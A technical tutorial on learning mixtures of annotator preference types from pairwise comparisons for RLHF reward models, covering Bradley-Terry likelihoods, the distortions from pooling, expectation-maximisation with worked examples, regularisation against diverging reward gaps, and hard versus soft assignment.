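# Learning mixtures of annotator preferences from pairwise comparisons with expectation-maximisation

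## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and hidden types of annotator

Developers of language models usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than writing down what makes an answer good. They fit a numerical score, the reward, that agrees with the recorded choices as closely as possible, then train the language model further to give answers with a high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually fits one reward for everybody, which assumes that the annotators, the people who compare the answers, all want the same thing and disagree only by chance. But Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, cite studies of preference data that found substantial, systematic disagreement among annotators beyond what random variation explains.

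A mixture model assumes that there are a few hidden types of annotator, each with its own reward function. This avoids assuming that all annotators share one reward function, without fitting a separate one for each person, for which there is seldom enough data. The model uses only the annotators' choices to estimate each type's reward function, the share of annotators in each type, and the type each annotator probably belongs to. Statisticians call the types latent classes or mixture components. The standard fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating who belongs to which type and refitting the reward functions.

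### From comparisons to a policy

A comparison is one annotator's choice between two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model links that choice to a reward function $r$ through the reward gap, the reward of the first response minus that of the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of tournament competitors, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

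Given $N$ comparisons, with $y_n^+$ the chosen and $y_n^-$ the rejected response, the reward model minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_n,y_n^+) - r(x_n,y_n^-)\big).$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train the whole network on this loss (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response leaves it unchanged. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

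The language model, seen as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt, is the policy. Training it on the reward means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big).$$

The second term penalises $\pi$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that the starting model rarely produces. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

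Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts that formula to write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, then minimises the same loss over the policy, with no separate reward model. It still has the pooling problem, because it changes how the reward is represented but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, offers no theory of "whose preferences count".

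### What a pooled fit learns

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.2. A then wins a fraction $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$ of the pooled comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fits that rate with a reward gap of 0.80 between A and B. This differs from the majority's gap of 2.20, the minority's gap of −1.39, and the average of the two weighted by group size, which is 1.12.

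This happens because pooling averages probabilities, and the logistic function flattens towards its ends. Raising a group's probability of choosing A from 0.90 to 0.99 more than doubles its reward gap but barely changes the pooled rate. The pooled gap can even have the opposite sign to the weighted mean of the groups' gaps. If 80% of annotators choose A with probability 0.65 and 20% choose it with probability 0.01, the pooled rate is 0.522, which gives a gap of 0.09, but the weighted mean is −0.42. The mean is not necessarily the better target, because a gap measures how consistently a group chooses, and reading it as how much the group cares takes a further assumption.

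The policy then magnifies the preferences in the pooled reward. In the 70/30 example, suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces A 69% of the time, which seems to reflect the votes fairly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A more than 99.9% of the time, and the 30% who mostly prefer B almost never see it.

How far must the pooled reward lie from a particular group's? Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a lower bound. They take the reward to be linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a feature vector of length at most $D$ and $\phi$ holds the weights to be learned. Write $\phi^*$ for the weights of the pooled reward, $\phi_u^*$ for those of group $u$, and $\eta(u)$ for the group's share of the population. Then

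$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}.$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the preferences of group $u$ are. Relative to some other group $j$, it is the distance between the preferences of $u$ and $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group other than $u$. The distance is total variation distance, which for a single comparison is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. The bound therefore rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences get more distinctive.

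The proof uses the fact that preference probabilities change by at most $4D$ per unit of change in $\phi$, so a large difference in probabilities requires a large difference in weights. Because the pooled probabilities are an average over groups, the triangle inequality then separates group $u$ from them. With only two groups, the separation is exact. In the 70/30 example, the groups differ by 0.7 and the majority's share is 0.7, so the minority's rate differs from the pooled rate by $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, which matches $0.69 - 0.20$.

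The bound is loose. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4 and two feature vectors differ by at most $2D$, so probabilities change by at most $D/2$ per unit of $\phi$, an eighth of the rate used in the proof. If A has the single feature 1/2 and B has −1/2, $\phi$ is the reward gap itself, and the minority's true distance from the pooled reward is 2.19. The published bound guarantees a distance of at least 0.245, and using the sharper slope raises this to 1.96. The bound also doesn't cover every group, because $\epsilon$ is positive only for a group that is strictly the farthest from some other group. The inequality may therefore give no guarantee for a small group whose tastes fall between those of two larger ones.

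A more serious difficulty lies in one step of the argument. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the pooled reward reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly, as the 0.80 gap reproduces the rate of 0.69. For one pair of responses that always works. For three it generally fails. A Bradley-Terry reward has to make gaps add up: the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Each group's reward obeys this rule, but averages of their probabilities do not. Extend the example with a response C that stands to B as B stands to A, and suppose annotators see the three pairs equally often:

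| Comparison | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Pooled rate | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| A over C | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Two reward gaps of 0.80 add up to 1.60, which predicts that A is preferred to C at a rate of 0.83, but the pooled rate is 0.71. The best-fitting single reward is a compromise that matches none of the three rates, and collecting more data does not fix this.

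With more types, a single reward can fail to capture any of the annotators' preferences. Suppose three equally common types have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each type prefers a response to the next one in its ranking with probability 0.9. Pooled across types, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.60. The best single reward gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, although every annotator has firm preferences. Fang and colleagues explain the general problem by noting that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, while a Bradley-Terry reward has only $n-1$ free parameters with which to match them. This kind of misfit can also reverse which responses the reward favours. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in which a statistic of the true log-odds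 favours one pair of responses over the other, but the best-fitting reward favours the opposite pair on average. The preferences in that example are not derived from a mixture.

In the bound, the misfit between the pooled probabilities and the fitted reward has to be subtracted from the distance between the group and the pool. In the table, this reduces the minority's distance on A against B from 0.49 to 0.44. The eightfold slack in the constant is more than enough to cover that reduction, so the inequality still holds there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it in general. The qualitative conclusion that small and distinctive groups fare worst seems safe, but the exact formula is less so. Much preference data also contains only one pair per prompt, in which case the misfit would not be visible within a prompt and would instead arise through the weights that different prompts share.

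*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the harm from pooling through the loss instead of the weights. It proves a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss of any single Bradley-Terry reward, however flexible, and this bound increases with the variance of the groups' preference probabilities. The formula averages each group's probability over pairs of responses that the language model generates, then takes the variance across groups. If the two responses are independent draws not yet labelled as winner and loser, that average is one half for every group by symmetry, so the variance is zero. The idea therefore works better when applied to each pair separately.

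For the original pair, the pooled reward has a loss of 0.62 (in natural-log units), and a predictor given each annotator's type has a loss of 0.38. The lower loss comes from the information about type. A mixture model without information about who is choosing also predicts 0.69 for this pair, so its loss is 0.62 too.

### Two likelihoods for one mixture

The mixture model has $K$ hidden types. Type $k$ has a reward function $r_k$ and a mixing weight $\alpha_k$, the share of annotators who belong to it, and the weights sum to one. Within a type the Bradley-Terry model holds. For one comparison by an unknown annotator,

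$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

What to do with many comparisons depends on whether the data show which ones came from the same person. Write $\Delta_k(n)$ for type $k$'s reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response in comparison $n$. Comparisons are anonymous if nothing links them to others by the same annotator, and the likelihood then sums over types afresh for each one:

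$$L_{\text{anon}} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, \sigma\big(\Delta_k(n)\big).$$

If the data carry annotator identities, with $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of comparisons by annotator $i$, the sum comes once per annotator and the product over that annotator's choices goes inside it:

$$L_{\text{id}} = \prod_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \prod_{n \in \mathcal{C}_i} \sigma\big(\Delta_k(n)\big).$$

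An identity here can be any consistent tag, such as a random number for each worker. Nobody needs a name or a demographic profile.

The two formulas differ only in the order of a sum and a product, and they coincide when every annotator makes one comparison. Otherwise they describe different populations. The anonymous likelihood treats each choice as if it came from a new annotator. The likelihood with identities keeps each annotator's type the same across all their choices, and assumes that those choices are independent given the type.

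Return to the 70/30 population and let each annotator judge two pairs of the same kind as A and B, where "A" marks the response that the majority favours. These are the probabilities of the possible outcomes:

| Two choices by one annotator | Ignoring identity | With identity |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.476 | 0.579 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.222 |
| B both times | 0.096 | 0.199 |

People who choose A once tend to choose it again, and people who choose B tend to stay with B. Hidden types therefore produce a surplus of consistent annotators, which can be seen only if the data record who made each choice. The same pooled rate could come from a single type that chooses A with probability 0.69, or from an even split between types that choose it with probabilities 0.99 and 0.39. Anonymous comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish either from the true population, because all three give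 A a probability of 0.69 in every comparison. With identities, the probability that an annotator chooses A twice is 0.476 under the single type, 0.566 under the even split and 0.579 under the true mixture. The single type is easy to reject, but telling the even split from the true mixture would take more annotators, or more choices from each.

Annotator identities matter just as much for inferring each annotator's type. One choice of A raises the probability that an annotator belongs to the majority type from 0.70 to 0.91, and a second raises it to 0.98. Two choices of B instead lower it from 0.70 to 0.04. This posterior probability is the annotator's responsibility for the majority type. With anonymous data, a model can compute responsibilities only from single choices, and a developer can't link them to people they might later serve. Whether the types are identifiable, how much data they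 require and what a fitted type means all depend on which likelihood the data permit.

### From market segments to reward models

Market researchers faced this problem decades before anyone fitted a reward model to chatbot answers. A survey yields too few choices per respondent to estimate that person's tastes, so researchers usually pooled everyone's choices. In 1989, Kamakura and Russell proposed dividing shoppers in scanner data into latent segments. *A Latent Class Binomial Logit Methodology* (Wedel and DeSarbo, 1993) is the closest forerunner of today's models. It divides subjects in paired-comparison experiments into classes, fits a separate logit model to each class, and applies the method to consumers' perceptions of risk. Wedel and DeSarbo's *A mixture likelihood approach for generalized linear models* (1995) extended the method to a broad family of regression models and supplied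 an EM algorithm to fit them.

In an application from the same year, pooling hid a small group of shoppers who preferred a local brand to the new product being tested. DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen (1995), in *Market Segmentation with Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, analysed interviews with 600 shoppers, each of whom chose 16 times among eight versions of a packaged food at varying prices. The sponsor wanted to know how a new diet product would do. In the pooled fit it had the highest utility of the eight, 2.13 on a scale where the local brand is zero. A fit with four segments raised the log-likelihood from −17,392 to −14,586 and also did better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Three of the segments liked the new product to varying degrees. The fourth, 6.8% of the sample, gave it a utility of −0.94, preferred the local brand to every national one, and was more than twice as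 sensitive to price as the pooled estimate implied. DeSarbo and colleagues could find these roughly 40 people because they knew which 16 choices came from each respondent, and their likelihood sums over segments once per respondent.

Econometricians developed the mixed logit, in which tastes can vary continuously across the population instead of falling into a few classes. *MixDPO* (2026) applies it to DPO by letting the strength of preference vary at random, and cites McFadden and Train's 2000 result that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model under mild conditions. Hidden types are the special case in which tastes take only a few distinct values.

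Researchers began working seriously on hidden types in reward modelling in 2024. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each of several clusters of simulated users. Their algorithm assigns each user to a cluster by multiplying together the probabilities of all that user's choices, so the data must record who made each choice. Shen and colleagues wanted to use large public datasets of binary preferences, and their model does not need user identities. It sums over types for each comparison and lets the mixing weights change with the prompt. A "subpopulation" in their model is therefore a property of the comparison, and the same annotator can belong to different subpopulations for different prompts.

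## Fitting the mixture by expectation-maximisation

If the data recorded each annotator's type, a developer could group the annotators by type, fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward to each group, and use each group's share of the annotators as its mixing weight. If the developer instead knew the rewards and the weights, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. EM starts from a guess and alternates between these two easy problems. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) gave the method its name and a general theory, after researchers had found it several times for particular models.

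The quantity to maximise is the likelihood with annotator identities. Write $\theta$ for all the rewards and mixing weights together, $M$ for the number of annotators, and $f_k(i)$ for the probability that a member of type $k$ would make exactly the choices that annotator $i$ made:

$$f_k(i) = \prod_{n\in\mathcal{C}_i}\sigma\big(\Delta_k(n)\big), \qquad \ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k f_k(i).$$

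The sum over types is inside the logarithm, so the log-likelihood doesn't split into a separate term for each type. Changing one type's reward changes how much each annotator's choices should count towards the other types.

### The two steps

Let $z_i$ be the type of annotator $i$. If the types were visible, the log-likelihood of the choices and types together, which statisticians call the complete-data log-likelihood, would be

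$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[z_i=k]\,\big(\log\alpha_k+\log f_k(i)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[z_i=k]$ is 1 if annotator $i$ has type $k$ and 0 otherwise. No sum over types remains inside a logarithm, so each type has its own term.

The E-step replaces each unknown indicator by its expected value under the current parameters $\theta^{t}$. That expected value is the annotator's responsibility:

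$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\alpha_k^{t} f_k^{t}(i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\alpha_l^{t} f_l^{t}(i)}.$$

This formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to reach an annotator of any type, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) state explicitly in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. The probability of the prompts then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The assumption is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to paid annotators at random, but doubtful when users write their own, because what someone asks about may itself be evidence of their type, which the formula ignores.

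The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and maximises

$$Q(\theta\mid\theta^{t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{ik}\big(\log\alpha_k+\log f_k(i)\big).$$

The weights and the rewards appear in different terms. For the weights, let $N_k=\sum_i\gamma_{ik}$ be the total responsibility of type $k$. Maximising $\sum_k N_k\log\alpha_k$ while the weights sum to one requires the ratio $N_k/\alpha_k$ to be the same for every type, and since the $N_k$ add up to $M$,

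$$\alpha_k^{t+1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\gamma_{ik}.$$

The new mixing weight is the average responsibility. For the rewards, each type has its own problem:

$$r_k^{t+1} = \arg\max_{r_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\gamma_{ik}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{C}_i}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_k(n)\big).$$

The reward update for each type uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with every comparison weighted by the current probability that its annotator belongs to that type. Existing reward-modelling code therefore needs only one extra number per annotator and type. An annotator who makes 500 comparisons counts once in the mixing weights but 500 times in the reward loss, so a few prolific annotators can dominate a type's reward function while barely affecting its estimated size.

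The same derivation covers anonymous comparisons, with one comparison per annotator.

### Why an exact iteration never lowers the likelihood

It isn't obvious that alternating between these problems makes progress on $\ell$, since neither step maximises it. The proof uses a lower bound on $\ell$. Take any table $q$ of non-negative numbers $q_{ik}$ that sum to one for each annotator, and define

$$F(q,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik}\log\frac{\alpha_k f_k(i)}{q_{ik}}.$$

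By the definition of responsibility, $\alpha_k f_k(i)$ equals $\gamma_{ik}(\theta)$ times annotator $i$'s total likelihood $\sum_l\alpha_l f_l(i)$. Substituting this into $F$ gives

$$\ell(\theta) = F(q,\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,\gamma_i(\theta)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $F$ never exceeds $\ell$, and the two are equal when $q$ holds the exact responsibilities. The E-step sets $q=\gamma(\theta^{t})$ and closes the gap. The M-step then raises $F$, because $F$ differs from $Q$ only by a term that doesn't depend on $\theta$. Hence

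$$\ell(\theta^{t+1}) \;\ge\; F(\gamma^{t},\theta^{t+1}) \;\ge\; F(\gamma^{t},\theta^{t}) \;=\; \ell(\theta^{t}).$$

The first inequality holds because $F$ is a lower bound, the second because of the M-step, and the equality because of the E-step. Dempster and colleagues prove the same result using Jensen's inequality. The interpretation used here comes from Neal and Hinton's *A View of the EM Algorithm* (1998), in which both steps increase the same function $F$, the E-step by changing $q$ and the M-step by changing $\theta$. Their version is more useful for reward models because it also covers algorithms that carry out either step only partly.

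EM guarantees only that $\ell$ doesn't fall from one iteration to the next and, under further conditions, that the parameters converge to a point where its slope is zero. A bad starting point can still lead to a poor solution. The speed near a solution depends on how much information is missing. The opening example of Dempster and colleagues uses counts of 197 animals in four categories, one of which combines two that the model distinguishes. In that example, the error shrinks to 13% of its previous size at each iteration. In a preference mixture, the missing information is the annotators' types, so EM is quick when people's choices make their types clear and slow when the types overlap.

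### Four annotators and three pairs

Four annotators judge the same three pairs of responses. Each pair comes from a different prompt, so a type's reward gap on one pair does not constrain its gap on another. The annotators answer 111, 110, 001 and 000, where 1 means choosing the first response and 0 the second. We fit two types, starting with equal mixing weights. Type 1 starts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 of choosing the first response in the three pairs, and type 2 starts with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

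The first annotator's answers have probability $0.7\times0.6\times0.5=0.21$ under type 1 and $0.3\times0.4\times0.5=0.06$ under type 2. The two types have equal weights, so the first annotator's responsibility for type 1 is $0.21/0.27=0.778$. The second annotator has the same responsibility, because their answers differ from the first annotator's only on the third pair, where both types choose either item with probability 0.5. The third and fourth annotators each have responsibility 0.222 for type 1. Each annotator's answers have total probability $0.5\times0.27=0.135$, so the log-likelihood of all four annotators' answers is $4\ln 0.135=-8.01$.

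In the M-step the average responsibility for type 1 is 0.5, so the weights don't move. Because each pair has its own free reward gap, the weighted Bradley-Terry fit simply reproduces the weighted share of annotators who chose the first response. On the first pair, for type 1, that share is

$$\frac{0.778+0.778}{0.778+0.778+0.222+0.222}=0.778.$$

The second pair gives the same result. On the third pair, the first and third annotators chose the first response, which gives $(0.778+0.222)/2=0.5$. Type 2 has the complementary values 0.222, 0.222 and 0.5. This M-step raises the bound $F$ from −8.01 to −7.66. The next E-step raises $F$ to $\ell$, which is now −7.24.

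| M-steps completed | Type 1's probability on pairs 1 and 2 | Type 1's reward gap on pairs 1 and 2 | First annotator's responsibility for type 1 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.85 and 0.41 | 0.778 | −8.01 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 1.25 | 0.925 | −7.24 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 2.51 | 0.993 | −6.15 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 5.01 | 0.99996 | −5.60 |
| 4 | 0.99996 | 10.02 | above 0.9999999 | −5.55 |

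The four annotators split two against two on every pair, so a single reward for all of them would give each choice probability 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −8.32. The mixture does better because the annotators who chose the first response in pair 1 also chose the first response in pair 2. Its log-likelihood approaches $4\log\tfrac14 \approx -5.55$. No model can do better on these data, because the four annotators gave four different sets of answers and the probabilities of those sets can't add up to more than one.

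### Reward gaps without limit

The values in the gap column double at every iteration. After the first M-step, type 1's probability on pairs 1 and 2 equals the first annotator's responsibility from the preceding E-step. The next E-step multiplies the evidence from the two pairs, which doubles the log-odds, and the M-step then sets the reward gap to this doubled value. The gap keeps growing, past 20 and then 40, while the log-likelihood levels off at −5.55. The log-likelihood would reach its maximum only at an infinite gap, so strictly speaking, the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist.

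The same problem affects the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate a condition that Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist unless the items can be split into two groups such that items from the first group won every comparison between the groups. For a prompt with only two responses, each response must therefore win at least once. When every observed choice agrees with a single ranking of the items, they call the data completely separated, and the fitted probability of every observed choice is 1. When only some of the comparisons force a probability of 1, the separation is quasi-complete. Type 1 approaches the quasi-complete case because its two annotators agree on the first two pairs and disagree on the third.

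A mixture makes the problem both more common and harder to notice. In the example, every pair has two votes for each response, so a check of the pooled data finds no problem. The votes become unanimous within each type only after EM has sorted the annotators. Each M-step also has a finite solution, because annotators who voted the other way keep a small positive responsibility, but the solutions diverge over successive iterations. Butler and Whelan remark that when an iterative fit reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some estimates don't exist. With EM, it is more likely that the log-likelihood stops changing while the rewards continue to change. The problem is most likely in small types, since a handful of people can easily agree on a pair by chance. A policy trained on such a reward would then be optimised as if their two or three votes were certain.

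A developer can prevent the fitted reward gap from growing without limit by subtracting a penalty, such as a multiple of the squared gap, from the M-step's objective. The log-likelihood can never rise above zero, while the penalty keeps growing with the gap, so the best gap is finite. A prior distribution on the rewards has the same effect. Dempster and colleagues show that it is enough to add the logarithm of the prior to $Q$ in the M-step, and the ascent proof then applies to the log-likelihood plus the log-prior.

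Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, work out a convenient case. They write each item's strength as $\lambda_j=e^{r_j}$ and give it a gamma prior with shape $a$ and rate $b$. The posterior mode then follows from repeating the update

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \frac{a-1+w_j}{b+\sum_{l\ne j} n_{jl}/(\lambda_j+\lambda_l)},$$

where $w_j$ is the number of comparisons that item $j$ won and $n_{jl}$ the number between $j$ and $l$. Inside a mixture, each type uses responsibility-weighted counts in place of whole numbers. Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ gives back maximum likelihood. For a single pair, solving for the point where the update stops changing gives

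$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}=\frac{a-1+w_1}{a-1+w_2}.$$

The prior therefore in effect gives each response $c=a-1$ extra wins. The rate $b$ drops out of the ratio and sets only the overall scale, so a prior with $a=1$ and a positive $b$ would not solve the problem.

Here is where EM ends up in the four-annotator example, from the same start, when every type gets $c$ imaginary votes for each response:

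| Imaginary votes $c$ | Probability on pairs 1 and 2 | Reward gap | Responsibility | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 | −5.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 2.99 | 0.997 | −5.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.789 | 1.32 | 0.933 | −7.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −8.32 |

With a penalty of half a vote on each side, the types remain distinct and the gap between them is believable for evidence from two people. A full vote on each side merges the types, and the fit is then no better than with a single reward. The penalty therefore helps determine whether the fit separates the types at all, as well as limiting extreme values. Its strength matters most when there are few annotators, and a developer can choose it by checking how well the fitted mixture predicts held-out comparisons.

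In this example, a heavier prior slows convergence because it pulls the types together, which makes each annotator's type harder to tell. Near the solution, the error shrinks to a fraction $c$ of its size per iteration, and $c$ is larger when the prior is heavier. Dempster and colleagues expected an informative prior to speed up convergence, because it reduces the share of information that is missing.

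### Soft and hard assignment

EM as described uses soft assignment, so an annotator with responsibilities of 0.7 and 0.3 contributes to both types in those proportions. Hard assignment gives all of that annotator's data to the likelier type. It takes less compute, since each comparison trains one reward model instead of $K$, and it resembles $k$-means clustering. Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues use soft assignment in EM-DPO.

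The two maximise different things. Hard assignment also climbs $F$, but only over tables $q$ whose entries are all 0 or 1. For such a table the best value of $F$ is

$$\ell_{\text{hard}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_k\big(\log\alpha_k+\log f_k(i)\big) = \ell(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\max_k\gamma_{ik}(\theta).$$

Soft EM increases $\ell$, while hard EM increases the sum of $\ell$ and a term that is never positive and is zero only when every annotator's type is certain. Hard EM can therefore improve its objective by moving the types further apart, which makes annotators look easier to classify. The tutorial *EM algorithm and variants* (2011) notes that winner-take-all methods such as hard EM search a reduced space that may not contain the maximum-likelihood solution.

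A second example shows the size of the distortion. Suppose two equally common types judge many pairs of the same kind. Type 1 chooses the first response with probability 0.7 and type 2 with probability 0.3, which puts type 1's true reward gap at 0.85. Let there be unlimited annotators, and start both methods at the true values. Soft EM stays there. With three comparisons each, annotators who chose the first response 3, 2, 1 or 0 times have responsibilities for type 1 of 0.93, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.07, and the weighted share of first choices comes out at exactly 0.70. Hard EM puts everyone with two or three first choices into type 1 and everyone else into type 2. It then settles at these values:

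| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators in the wrong type | Type 1's fitted probability | Type 1's fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 3 | 22% | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 11 | 8% | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The exaggeration arises because hard EM sorts annotators by the same choices that it then uses to refit the rewards. If a member of type 1 happens to choose the second response twice, hard EM assigns that annotator to the other type and no longer uses those untypical choices to fit type 1. The remaining choices make type 1 look more uniform than it is. With three comparisons per annotator, the first hard iteration raises the hard objective from −2.30 to −2.24 per annotator but lowers the actual log-likelihood from −2.04 to −2.08.

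Hard assignment can even produce distinct types when the annotators don't differ. If every annotator chooses at random and makes three comparisons, sorting them by their majority choice yields one group that prefers the first response 75% of the time and another that prefers it 25% of the time. Soft EM increases a likelihood that, with equal mixing weights, is highest when both types choose at random.

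The result of hard assignment can depend heavily on whether the mixing weights are included. The rule of Chakraborty and colleagues leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that all types are equally common. In the previous section's population, 70% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9 and 30% choose it with probability 0.2. Suppose each annotator makes two comparisons. For an annotator who chooses A once and B once, the two choice probabilities multiply to 0.09 under the majority type and 0.16 under the minority type. Without weights, all of these annotators, 22% of the population, are assigned to the minority, although 57% of them belong to the majority. One such step from the true parameters gives a minority share of 42%. With weights, all the mixed annotators are assigned to the majority instead, and the minority's share is 20%. Averaging the responsibilities gives the true share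 of 30%.

Hard and soft assignment give nearly the same results when annotators make dozens of comparisons and the types differ clearly, because responsibilities are then close to 0 or 1 and the extra term in $\ell_{\text{hard}}$ vanishes. When most annotators make only a few comparisons, soft assignment is safer, and a large gap between types in a hard fit is weak evidence that the types differ that much.

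### When the rewards are neural networks

The M-step has an exact solution when each pair has its own free gap. A neural reward model has no such formula, and training $K$ networks to convergence at every iteration would waste computation. The ascent proof requires only $Q(\theta^{t+1}\mid\theta^{t})\ge Q(\theta^{t}\mid\theta^{t})$, so any M-step that improves $Q$ is enough. Dempster and colleagues call this generalised EM. In practice, the M-step consists of some number of gradient steps on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, starting from the current networks. EM-DPO, for instance, uses five EM iterations and a single training epoch.

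A single gradient step is the extreme case. When the responsibilities are exact, the gradient of $Q$ at the current parameters equals the gradient of $\ell$:

$$\nabla\log\sum_k\alpha_k f_k(i)=\sum_k\gamma_{ik}\,\nabla\big(\log\alpha_k+\log f_k(i)\big).$$

Generalised EM with one small step per iteration is therefore ordinary gradient ascent on the mixture likelihood, and a developer could train on $\ell$ directly with automatic differentiation. EM's practical advantage is that it saves computation by reusing each set of responsibilities for many gradient steps, since each E-step runs all $K$ networks on all the comparisons.

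The E-step also needs care with arithmetic. Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to represent. In 32-bit arithmetic, 150 comparisons with probability 0.5 each already round to zero, and if that happens for every type the responsibility becomes zero divided by zero. The remedy is to add logarithms. For each annotator and type, compute

$$s_{ik}=\log\alpha_k+\sum_{n\in\mathcal{C}_i}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_k(n)\big),$$

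subtract the annotator's largest $s_{ik}$ from all of them, and only then exponentiate and rescale. The subtraction cancels in the ratio, and at least one term is now exactly 1. The logarithm of the logistic function needs similar treatment: $\min(t,0)-\log(1+e^{-|t|})$ equals $\log\sigma(t)$ and never overflows.

```
input:  comparisons grouped by annotator (C_1, ..., C_M)
        number of types K, penalty R, tolerance tol
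start:  alpha_k = 1/K; reward networks r_1, ..., r_K that differ

repeat
    # E-step: all of an annotator's comparisons together
    for each annotator i:
        for each type k:
            s[i,k] = log(alpha_k) + sum of logsigmoid(gap_k(n)), n in C_i
        top        = max over k of s[i,k]
        L[i]       = top + log(sum over k of exp(s[i,k] - top))
        gamma[i,k] = exp(s[i,k] - L[i])            for each k

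    objective = sum over i of L[i]  -  sum over k of R(r_k)
    stop if objective rose by less than tol

    # M-step: hold gamma fixed
    alpha_k = mean over i of gamma[i,k]            for each k
    for each type k:
        take gradient steps on r_k that increase
            sum over i of gamma[i,k] * (sum of logsigmoid(gap_k(n)), n in C_i)
            - R(r_k)

return r_1..r_K, alpha, gamma
```

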